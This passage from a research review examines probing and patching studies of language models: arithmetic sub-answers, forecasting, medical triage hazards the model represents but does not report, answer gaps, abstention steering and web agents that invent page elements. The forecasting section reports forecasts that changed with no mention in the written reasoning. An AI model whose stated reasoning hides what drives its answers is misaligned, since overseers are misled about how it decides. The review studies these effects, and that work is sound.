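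If a patch carries the 4 from the second problem into the first, the model should compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Five tokens lie between b's equation and the position that predicts the answer digit: the semicolon, the letter and question mark of "a?", and the "a" and "=" of the line that the model completes. If the model passes an already computed value of b forward through these positions, patching all five should produce the 5.

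Replacing the vectors at all five positions after every layer gave the predicted answer in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs, while replacing the vectors at the number that differed, such as the 2 in "3 + 2", gave it in 88 to 90%.

The model could also have stored b at the end of its equation and fetched it from there. Shalev Merin tested this with pairs that differ only in the first number of b's equation, such as "3 + 2" and "4 + 2". Both equations end in the same token, so a patch at the final 2 adds no new digit, but it would carry over the new sum if the model had computed it there. The patch produced the predicted answer in only 6% of pairs.

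Pairs with equal answers can't test whether the model had already finished the whole calculation, because it would then hold a 6 for both problems and exchanging the two values would change nothing. Shalev Merin therefore added pairs with different answers but the same number added to b. The table shows how often each replacement produced the predicted answer.

| Vectors replaced | Equal answers | Different answers |
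|---|---|---|
| The number that differs | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
| All five positions after b's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
| End of b's equation, when only its first number differs | 6% | 7% |

The 8% is above zero but below the 10% that Shalev Merin set in advance as the minimum for a positive result. The model may carry a weak version of the answer, or of b together with the number it has to add. Most of the effect comes from the "=" just before the answer. In Kudo and colleagues' format, that token is part of the model's output, so this effect would still fit their view that models don't derive the answer while reading.

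For correct direct answers, then, the patches support Kudo and colleagues' claim about the sub-answer much better than their own probe did. Qwen2.5 7B reads the two numbers very late, instead of adding them early and passing along only the sum. Replacing the vector of the number that differs still changed 40 to 70% of equal-answer pairs after layer 22 of 28, but only 1 to 2% after layer 23. The tests can't show whether the model then computes b as a separate step. With single digits, it could also have memorised the answer to each combination of three numbers.

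The result comes from one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues studied, at one level of difficulty. It also covers only problems that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't explain the model's errors. On the problems used for the first direct-answer tests, Qwen2.5 7B was right 88% of the time when b was a sum and 64% when b was a difference. When both steps were subtractions, it was right 38% of the time.

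Kudo and colleagues suggested that models probably don't represent the sub-answers when they fail. In Shalev Merin's data, among problems with the same two operations, the probe for b was about four points less accurate on wrongly answered problems than on correctly answered ones, which could be due to chance. Across all problems, the probe was slightly more accurate on the wrongly answered ones (77% versus 73%), but most of the errors came from double subtractions, where b is easiest to read. Probing for b therefore does little to explain why this model gets a problem wrong.

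### Information that is present but unused

Shalev Merin also checked the clamp on a two-hop question, which gives the clearest case of readable but unused information. Qwen2.5 7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Replacing the part of the vector that encodes the country with another country's, at the city's last token, made the model give the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. At the last prompt position, a simple classifier could identify the country 92 to 100% of the time from layer 12 on, but the clamp never changed the answer there, and neither did replacing the whole vector at any tested layer up to layer 20.

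The copy of the country at the last position plays no part in the answer, even when the model is right. The model uses the copy at the city's name, and already does so at layer 4. If the model had answered such a question wrongly, a researcher who probed only the last position might have concluded from the unused copy that the model had the country and failed at the second hop. The same model forms an intermediate result early when it recalls facts, but seems to leave the work until late when it does arithmetic.

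Looped models raise the same problem, because extra loops might serve as a hidden chain of thought. When Ouro 1.4B had to answer GSM8K questions directly, it got 6.5% right after one loop and 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain came with the second loop, which also helps Ouro on tests without arithmetic, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model computes intermediate steps.

Shalev Merin looked for such a step in problems like "Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13." The answer is 47, and the model never writes the intermediate total, 60. Just before the model wrote the last digit, its vectors passed the operation swap, though the total explained less than 1% of the remaining variance. But adding the 3 from 13 to the 7 from 47 also gives the last digit of 60, so no probe can distinguish a model that computed the total first from one that has the answer and a copy of the 13.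 Clamping the total changed the answer in 4% of pairs, and clamping a random part of the vector changed it in 0.3%, so the total's role is unresolved.

### Forecasts that are largely fixed before the reasoning

A July 2026 study of language models that forecast events suggests the opposite. The researchers worked mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model fine-tuned for forecasting, and made it answer before it had reasoned. A single pass was enough to recover the answer and confidence it would later give. They used the spread of these early answers to decide which questions needed reasoning, which cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47% without losing accuracy. When they removed an influential source from the prompt, the forecast often changed with no mention of the difference in the written reasoning. Probes on the model's internal vectors predicted the direction of the change in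 84% of cases.

The two findings are compatible, because the later reasoning doesn't necessarily depend on an answer that can be recovered early. Qwen2.5 7B could answer 69% of the two-step problems directly, yet when it wrote a chain, it seems to have computed b again from the equation it had copied. A forecaster might likewise reach the same judgement twice. The tasks also differ. A model can form an overall impression of the evidence in one pass and gain little from writing it out, whereas an exact sum needs an exact intermediate value.

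Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, compared early and late answers on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and a test of factual accuracy. They trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B models at seven stages of training. In 10 of 16 tests, the probes did better before the model wrote anything than the model did in its written answers. But a probe's success on a question at that point barely predicted whether the model would later get it right. The model's state at the end of its reasoning predicted this much better. When they varied the reasoning text, its content mattered far more than the extra computation from a longer output.

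This supports the view that writing changes what the model can conclude, at least on these tasks. The high early scores are less convincing because the probing method also trains a small change to the model's input embeddings, so it can solve part of the task itself. On the easiest multiple-choice version of one logic task, the method scored 57% even on a model with random weights, where guessing would give 25%, so part of its success there can't come from anything the model had learned.

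### Why output scores cannot separate reading from writing

Neurologists can test reading and writing separately in people, because some brain injuries destroy the ability to read but spare writing, and others do the reverse. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tried to build an equivalent test for small language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, which would be simpler than examining their internals, but found that three successive designs could not work.

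The first design measured comprehension by whether a model gives the correct word a higher probability than one competitor. It measured production by whether the model writes the correct word under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Suppose both words are single tokens. If the model writes the correct word F, then

P(F) ≥ P(w) for every token w in the vocabulary.

The competitor is one of those tokens, so F must also beat it, barring exact ties. A model that passes the production test must therefore also pass the comprehension test, whatever happens inside it.

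A model can easily pass a comprehension test that compares the correct word with one competitor, yet write the wrong word. If the correct word has a probability of 0.3, the competitor 0.1 and some third word 0.5, the model passes the test but writes the third word. This doesn't necessarily mean that it reads better than it writes, since it is easier for the correct word to be more probable than one competitor than to be the most probable word in the whole vocabulary.

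Words of several tokens offer a partial solution. Suppose the correct word's two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the competitor's have 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the correct word's first token, and it will finish the word if no other continuation exceeds 0.3. Yet the competitor is the more probable word, at 0.36 against 0.18. For a fair comparison, both words must have several tokens, and the same number of them. In a set of 50 items built for this purpose, only one pair met both conditions in both tokenizers.

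Saldaña Ulloa next ablated one component at a time to see whether some ablations damaged comprehension more than production. This comparison requires a common scale for the two kinds of damage, but none of the scales tried worked. A few ablations did so much more damage than the rest that three indices mostly measured overall damage to the model. Converting the damage to ranks solved that problem, but scores based on ranks have a fixed maximum. With several hundred components, chance alone produced scores so close to that maximum that no component could stand out.

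The last attempt asked whether the two kinds of damage rise and fall together. They did, but the scores guarantee much of this. Let t be the log-probability of the correct word, r that of the competitor and m that of the most probable token. The scores are then

comprehension = t − r and production = t − m.

An ablation that lowers t by 2 and leaves r and m unchanged lowers both the comprehension and production scores by 2, even if it doesn't affect a shared ability to read and write. Changes in t alone accounted for 57% of the variance in damage to comprehension and 96% of the variance in damage to production. Removing t from the comparison eliminated about two thirds of the association between the two kinds of damage, and the rest was barely distinguishable from chance.

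Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no pair of output scores can separate reading ability from writing ability in a model that does both through a single next-token distribution. The proof covers only single-token words under greedy decoding, and the broader conclusion rests on the failure of these designs. The conclusion also applies only to measurements of the output, so reading and writing could still depend on different components inside the model. Saldaña Ulloa leaves open whether scoring longer generated text, or training a model with separate pathways for reading and writing, could separate the two abilities.

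## Missed medical emergencies that the model represents internally

When a language model misses a medical emergency, it may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may represent the danger internally and still give a reassuring answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability without actionability* that models often represent dangers they fail to report. A probe separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model itself flagged fewer than half of the dangerous ones. They tried four ways to correct the errors, but most of the errors remained.

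### The 400 patient cases

A physician invented half of the cases. The other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged whether each case contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. They found hazards in 144 of the 400 cases.

The models answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as flagging a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 40 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, flagged 51 hazards (35%).

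Basu and colleagues then trained linear probes on Qwen's internal vectors to separate hazards from harmless cases. They scored the probes by AUROC, which Gong also used for the n-back probes. AUROC here is the chance that a random hazard scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counting as half. The best probe, at layer 23, reached 0.982. They subtracted the model's 45% from the probe's 98% and reported a 53-point gap between what the model represents internally and what it outputs.

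### Cases corrected and cases broken

The first repair attempt used Steerling-8B. For each case, Basu and colleagues changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard. Oddly, switching these concepts off worked best.

The second used a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values in the cases where Qwen had detected a hazard.

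The third and fourth attempts both steered Qwen along the difference between the average vector for detected hazards and the average for missed ones:

h′ = h + α(m_detected − m_missed) / ‖m_detected − m_missed‖,

where α sets the strength. The third did this at layer 22. Basu and colleagues call it activation patching, although it is a form of steering. The fourth did it at layer 23 with what they call a truthfulness separator vector. The two are so similar that the study really tests three kinds of repair.

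| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
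| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases, and they look much like noise. If the model had answered those 132 hazards again, with its usual 36% chance of flagging each one, it would have corrected about 30 misses and missed about 30 hazards it had caught before. Switching off random concepts gave similar numbers. The original answers involved random sampling, so chance may account for many of the changes.

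At α = 5, strong steering in Qwen did better than steering in a random direction. α = 10 gave the best result, but the researchers ran out of computing time for the random control. They also don't report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. A vector that pushed every case towards an alarm would correct many misses and undo few correct detections, so these figures can't show whether the model became better at telling hazards from harmless cases.

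### The gap on a common scale

The 53-point gap is an AUROC minus a sensitivity, and the two measure different things. AUROC measures how well a system ranks hazards above harmless cases, while sensitivity also depends on the system's alarm threshold. A system could rank every hazard above every harmless case, for an AUROC of 1, and still flag only 45% of the hazards because its threshold was too high.

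The gap between the probe and Qwen is smaller when both are scored on the same metric. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and Qwen 70%, a difference of 26 points. The probe's AUROC is 0.98 and Qwen's is 0.65. Because Qwen's answers are yes or no, its AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it flagged (0.451) and the share of harmless cases it left unflagged (0.844).

The list of phrases also made Qwen look worse than it was. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which matched nothing on the list. With a better list, Qwen flagged 73% of the hazards and missed 39 instead of 79. So in about half of the hazards first counted as missed, Qwen had already recommended action. Basu and colleagues argue that the original list affected steered and unsteered answers equally,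 but some of the "corrections" may have changed only Qwen's wording. The steering vectors were also derived from the original "flagged" and "missed" groups, so they may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

Making a model choose from lettered options can change how well it appears to triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers, but chose the matching letter only 4 times out of 25 when it had to pick from A to D. On 60 cases from an earlier study, however, six models scored slightly lower in free text than in the original lettered format (78.7% versus 81.8%). Four of those cases were clear emergencies, and every free-text answer to them that was scored as not urgent enough still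 advised same-day care.

### What else could separate the cases

The hazards and the harmless cases came mostly from different sources.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-written cases | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier could ignore the medical content and give every physician-written case a 1 and every real message a 0. It would rank a random hazard above a random harmless case with probability 132/144 × 188/256 = 0.67 and tie them with probability 0.30. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be about 0.83. It would also classify 80% of the cases correctly, ten points more than Qwen. These figures follow from Basu and colleagues' case counts, but they do not appear in the paper. Basu and colleagues report no control for source and no probe results for either source alone.

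The source of the cases can't explain the whole result, though. The 144 hazards and 256 harmless cases form 36,864 pairs, and the best probe ranked the harmless case above the hazard in only about 680 of them. Even if all of those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the AUROC within that group would still be about 0.92. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.70. These bounds are approximate because they treat the cross-validation scores as a single ranking.

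The probe could also be using wording to separate the physician's hazards from the physician's harmless cases. It already reached 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest tested. It read an average over all the input tokens, which at such an early layer probably reflects little more than which words a case contains. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a probe that separates two sets of items to beat the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between them.

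*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared its probes with a baseline classifier that only counted words. The probes, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, identified which capabilities a query required with 94% accuracy, while the baseline reached 83%. On queries with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the baseline to 39%. The probes therefore picked up information beyond word counts, but much less than the 94% suggested. The triage study has no such baseline.

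A probe can also work well overall but fail on the cases that the model gets wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes on ordinary cases to predict whether a piece of reasoning was valid, and their accuracy fell to chance or below on the cases that fooled the model. The probe in the triage study did not have this problem. It put so few pairs in the wrong order that it must have ranked Qwen's missed hazards above harmless cases at least 97% of the time. Qwen's vectors clearly contain information that distinguishes the hazards it missed, but it is much less certain that the model had combined that information into a judgement of danger.

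### Why the triage repairs may have missed their target

The probe averaged activations over the whole case, while the steering changed only the last position. Shalev Merin's experiments showed that a model may not use information at the position where a probe can read it. The steering vector also differed from the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases (their cosine was only 0.50). Adding the steering vector therefore does not test whether the model uses what the probe found.

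In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave 60 cases to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, with either an open question or four lettered options. Probes on the models' activations over the case text separated emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. At the position where the model chooses a letter, urgency was harder to decode, and the medical features the researchers had identified were inactive. The lettered options lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 points, but the other two models did somewhat better with them. These measurements suggest that the representation of urgency weakens between the case and the answer, but without an intervention they can't show that this causes the errors.

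Changing the autoencoder's features had no effect at all, probably because the autoencoder was too poor to test the method. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensated for the change. They trained the autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active on every token, so changing 20 of them probably altered little. The ready-made autoencoder that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used for Qwen3 8B allows only 100 active features per token.

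The choice of features was doubtful too. More than a fifth of the features (3,695) were significantly associated with hazards, and any feature that responds to the physician's writing style would be as well. Most of the missed hazards were physician-written, so raising such a feature to its usual level in detected hazards would hardly change its value. The null result is weak evidence about what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

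Basu and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that words such as "911" and "emergency" never ranked near the top of its predictions. Even when the model detected the hazard, these words had an average rank of about 13,000 in the last layer. They infer that the model handles hazards through distributed representations. But at the last prompt position, the logit lens shows candidates for the first word of the reply, and a free-text reply rarely starts with "911".

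### Answers that a model recognises but does not produce

A fairer way to compare internal and expressed knowledge is to use one measure for both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this for facts such as who wrote a book or who made a vehicle. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. They defined knowledge as

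K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Candidate answers can be scored using the probabilities that a model assigns to its output, which measures external knowledge, or using a probe on its vectors, which measures internal knowledge. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when the score was the probability of writing each answer, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe was used.

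Across about 1,700 questions and three models, internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is better evidence of a gap than the triage figures, but the probe still had an advantage. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 questions of the same kinds, while the external measures had no such training. The probe was also given the correct answer and only had to recognise it. A model may recognise a name that it can't retrieve, as people do.

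Letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates whenever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Most of the potential improvement therefore depends on getting the model to produce the correct answer.

Sometimes the right answer can be found without training a probe. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that correct answers often appear among a model's most probable tokens even when it answers wrongly or says it is unsure. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1% of cancer-treatment questions, leading models' written reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision did not follow it. A model can mention a step without judging it to be right, so even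 these figures may overstate how often models know the right step but fail to choose it.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight models yes/no questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The right answers followed from the prompt but contradicted common sense. On 80 such questions, the best linear probe for each model was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35 to 52.5% of the time. Both figures are accuracies, so the comparison avoids the triage study's problem with scales.

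Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct label partly coincided with the form of the question, so the probe could have scored well partly by detecting that form. Its near-perfect score even in a model with half a billion parameters is consistent with this concern. Ding and Zhang therefore built stricter tests that separate a direct cause from a common cause or a mere correlation. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the probe and the model's yes/no answers were both right on every item in these tests, so the results support the probe but show no gap between it and the model's answers.

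Trying to repair the errors by pushing Qwen 2.5 7B's activations along a single direction changed its accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing its whole vector at layer 27 with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. Ding and Zhang treat this as evidence that the full vector carries information the single direction lacks. However, these were yes-or-no questions, so answering at random would also correct about half of the wrong answers. Random replacement vectors did worse than this, but 57% of 42 is too close to half to be strong evidence.

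Changing the format of the answer worked far better. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26.3% when it had to say whether one thing caused another, and 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The model evidently had the information it needed to answer correctly, at least when the prompt spelled out both directions.

### Multiple-choice answers repaired case by case

In Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, the correction differs from question to question. Their method, KAPPA, uses two linear probes on the same vector. A knowledge probe scores each option by how likely it is to be correct, and a prediction probe scores it by how likely the model is to choose it. KAPPA then makes the smallest change to the vector that brings the second set of scores into line with the first. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

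h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(Kᵀh − Pᵀh),

where the columns of K and P are the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes. Suppose the prediction scores for options A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, and the knowledge scores are 1, 2 and 0. After the change, the prediction scores are also 1, 2 and 0, which favours B. If the two sets already agree, the vector stays as it is. Park and colleagues also tested versions that amplify the knowledge scores.

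The table compares KAPPA, applied at six layers, with steering along one fixed direction. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and the GSM8K problems here are multiple-choice.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Fixed direction | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
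| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

KAPPA beat the fixed direction on every row, which is good evidence for adapting the correction to each question, but it did not beat the knowledge probe on any row. In effect, KAPPA passes the probe's choice on to the model's output. This counts as expressing the model's own knowledge only if the probe's choice reflects that knowledge.

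A probe that outperforms a model may not always show that the model represents the right answer. Park and colleagues trained each probe on labelled questions from the same benchmark. On benchmarks of school and university knowledge, the probes were hardly better than the models. They were much better on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where the right answers follow patterns that a probe could learn. For example, the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13 to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51%. The probes may simply have learned that "undetermined" is often the right answer on this benchmark.

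The method transferred poorly between most benchmarks, though it sometimes helped on a related benchmark with a different number of answer options. When Qwen answered in free text, the method raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowered it slightly on GSM8K.

### Abstaining on the right questions

Research on abstention (declining to answer) shows why counting only corrected cases can mislead. In one informal experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer only 24% of unanswerable questions, although a probe separated them from answerable ones with 97% balanced accuracy. The two kinds of question came from different sources, as in the triage study.

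Steering can easily make a model abstain more, so it can look successful if a study reports only the questions that call for abstention. At the highest steering strength tested in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), which tested questions about stereotypes, steering with a fixed direction switched answers to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, but also on 20.8% of questions with a clear answer. Among the questions about religion, accuracy on those with a clear answer fell from 48% to 8%.

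*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) describes pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should make a model abstain, such as asking who wrote a real novel or an invented one. Directions from these pairs changed the behaviour of Qwen3 4B more than directions from separately collected questions did. They still made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, because the same vector is applied to every question.

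For models that answer questions about images, *Dr. No* (2026) addresses this by using the abstention signal in each input. In one example with an unanswerable question, the signal was high and steering turned a wrong answer into an abstention. In another, the question was answerable, the signal was low, and the model's correct answer did not change. These are only two examples, and the signal transferred unevenly to other kinds of unanswerable questions.

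### What the successful repairs had in common

KAPPA and *Dr. No* adapt the correction to the input, while the triage steering added the same vector to every case. A fixed vector can change a model's threshold for raising an alarm, but it can't identify which patient is in danger. That information has to come from the model's own vectors, at a position where later layers will use it. Fixed steering did help Llama on TruthfulQA, but KAPPA helped more on the same questions.

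The larger gains also came when the model chose from a few options. Garcia retrained a model to output counts that its vectors already contained, and the same retraining worked when the model chose among nine digits but failed when it generated text freely. KAPPA's small gain in free text fits this pattern. Triage is harder still, because the model has to write a whole recommendation, which a program or a person then has to classify.

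Most of the successful repairs also used labelled examples of the task. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) studied questions about images of documents and other visual material. Qwen2.5-VL 32B answered 68% of simple questions about colour and shape correctly, while a probe reached 93%. After they fine-tuned the middle layers and then the lower layers on such questions, the model reached 96% and the probe 98%. On questions that required reading words, the best fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy only from 54% to 75%, and a ten-point gap between the model and the probe remained.

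As with Garcia's retrained digits, this success doesn't prove that the untrained model had reached the right answer but failed to output it. The training may have taught the model to form the judgement from information it already had.

Researchers could test this for triage with pairs of cases that differ in one medically decisive detail, such as the dose of a drug, so that the hazardous and harmless cases share a source and most of their wording. If they replaced only the part of the vector that represents danger, the model's advice should become urgent for the dangerous dose and stay reassuring for the safe one.

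## Web agents that act on page elements that do not exist

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. Agents sometimes choose actions that aren't available. *StateMirror* (2026) reports at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task.

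In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal cause of this kind of error in web agents. They ran Qwen2.5 7B on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of the available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy one action from the list. Over 300 runs, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

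In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list of page elements contained no such box. Every action includes a selector, code that tells the browser which element to use, and the model had made this one up. A valid action would have been to click the "Shop" link at the top of the page.

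Many of the errors follow this pattern. When the researchers applied the logit lens at the point where the model names the element, the late layers favoured words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". They conclude that the model commits to a general strategy without checking whether the page allows it. This describes the wrong answers well but does little to explain them, because in the last layers the logit lens mostly shows what the model is about to write.

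The definition of the error is also broad. It covers any action not on the list, so it could include a selector the model copied with one bracket missing. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues class a missing bracket as a different, "surface-level" failure. Neither version reports how many errors of each kind occurred.

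### The search for responsible components

Researchers who look for circuits usually assume localisation, meaning that a few components at a few positions produce the behaviour. *ReDeEP* (2024) found that models answering from retrieved documents hallucinate when MLPs add too much remembered knowledge and attention heads copy too little from the text. This suggests where to look in web agents, since the same imbalance could make an agent write down a typical search box instead of copying an entry from the list of page elements.

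Aghzal and colleagues first tested single components on valid actions. They multiplied the output of one MLP at a time by ten, and added noise to one attention head at a time. Most changes had little effect, and those that broke an action produced errors unlike the model's natural ones. For example, when they amplified the MLP in layer 15, the model replaced a valid selector with "VA R-1000000000" and more zeros. They infer that no single component causes the natural errors. But a tenfold increase pushes the model far outside its normal range, so the garbled output reveals little about what layer 15 normally does.

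They then changed several components at once. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invalid actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. Valid actions are about twice as common, so at these rates the share of invalid actions would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

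The researchers conclude that the computation is spread over many components. They may be right, but the small effect could have other causes. Tripling a head's output amplifies everything it copies, including information about the wrong entries. The researchers also made all these changes at the point where the model names the element, after it had written its thought and begun the action. Their steering experiments worked much better a few tokens earlier.

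### Which part of the prompt matters

To find out which part of the prompt leads to the error, they took cases where the model had written "Search" and added noise to one part at a time. Noise in the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description or at the start of the selector left it at 0.67 or above. They then restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 produced the largest recovery, 0.36.

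The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0), and restoring the final vector would bring the word back whatever mechanism had produced it. The drop to 0.33 does point to the action list, but that list is much longer than the task description, so adding noise to it damages more of the prompt.

The experiment also doesn't show which property of the list causes the error. The model might invent a search box because the list contains something similar, contains nothing useful, or is too long to search reliably. In the Eiffel Tower example, a researcher can swap one landmark for another and predict the new answer, but here it isn't clear what to swap.

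The relevant part of the prompt also varies from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector earlier. Adding noise to the action list did not change its choice in those steps, because it could recover the selector from the record of its own actions. The noise did change its choice when the selector appeared only in the list. An average over all steps would therefore mix two different ways of choosing a valid action.

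Activation patching works best on two prompts that differ in a single respect. Such pairs are rare for agents, because their valid and invalid actions come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues describe this as a failure of stationarity, the assumption that runs stay comparable from one step to the next. They tried to build pairs by removing the model's valid choice from the list of actions and running the model again. It produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases and otherwise picked another valid one. By the next step, the model chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared only about half their words.

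This rules out comparing later steps, but the first step can still be compared because the two prompts differ there in only one list entry. The 38% of cases that produced an error are therefore usable pairs for that step, much like the prompts in which Shalev Merin changed a single digit. They would show what the model does when the action it would otherwise take is unavailable, though some natural errors may arise differently.

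### Predicting the error before the model writes anything

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict whether the next action would be invalid. At the last prompt position, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80. Probes at the start of the selector did better. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has committed to the error before it starts to write. This would violate temporal locality, the assumption that the model makes a decision at the single point where the error appears.

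A probe could predict an error from the vector at the end of the prompt even if the model has not yet computed the wrong action. The vector may reflect anything that makes errors more likely, such as the kind of website or the length of the list. The prompt also includes verdicts on the agent's earlier steps, so the probe could learn that an agent that has just failed tends to fail again.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how much differences in task difficulty can matter. In one example, an agent tries two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, because it gives every run the same score. When they compared only runs of the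 same task by the same model, probes on internal vectors early in a run had an average AUC of about 0.51. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 after the first round of a game-like task, but it does not make that comparison, so the figure may largely reflect which tasks are hard.

These two studies predict the outcome of a whole run, so they don't refute the 0.80 for a single action. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It used internal vectors to predict wrong tool calls, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79. But nearly all the errors came from tool lists for which the study had example requests for at least two tools. Knowing only whether a list was of this kind gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75, without using the model. Within those lists, the AUC of the internal signal fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

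Two simple experiments could clarify what the web-agent probe detects. The first is to sample several actions from the same prompt. If only some are valid, the prompt did not determine whether the action would be valid, and no probe on the vector at the end of the prompt could distinguish them, because that vector is identical each time. The second is to add the invented search box to the list of page elements, so that the same action would be valid. The probe's prediction should then change if it detects that the box is missing, but not if it detects only the intention to search.

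The researchers suggest that a commitment may build up over several steps. Their results can't show whether it does, because all three positions they probed belong to the same step.

### What steering repairs

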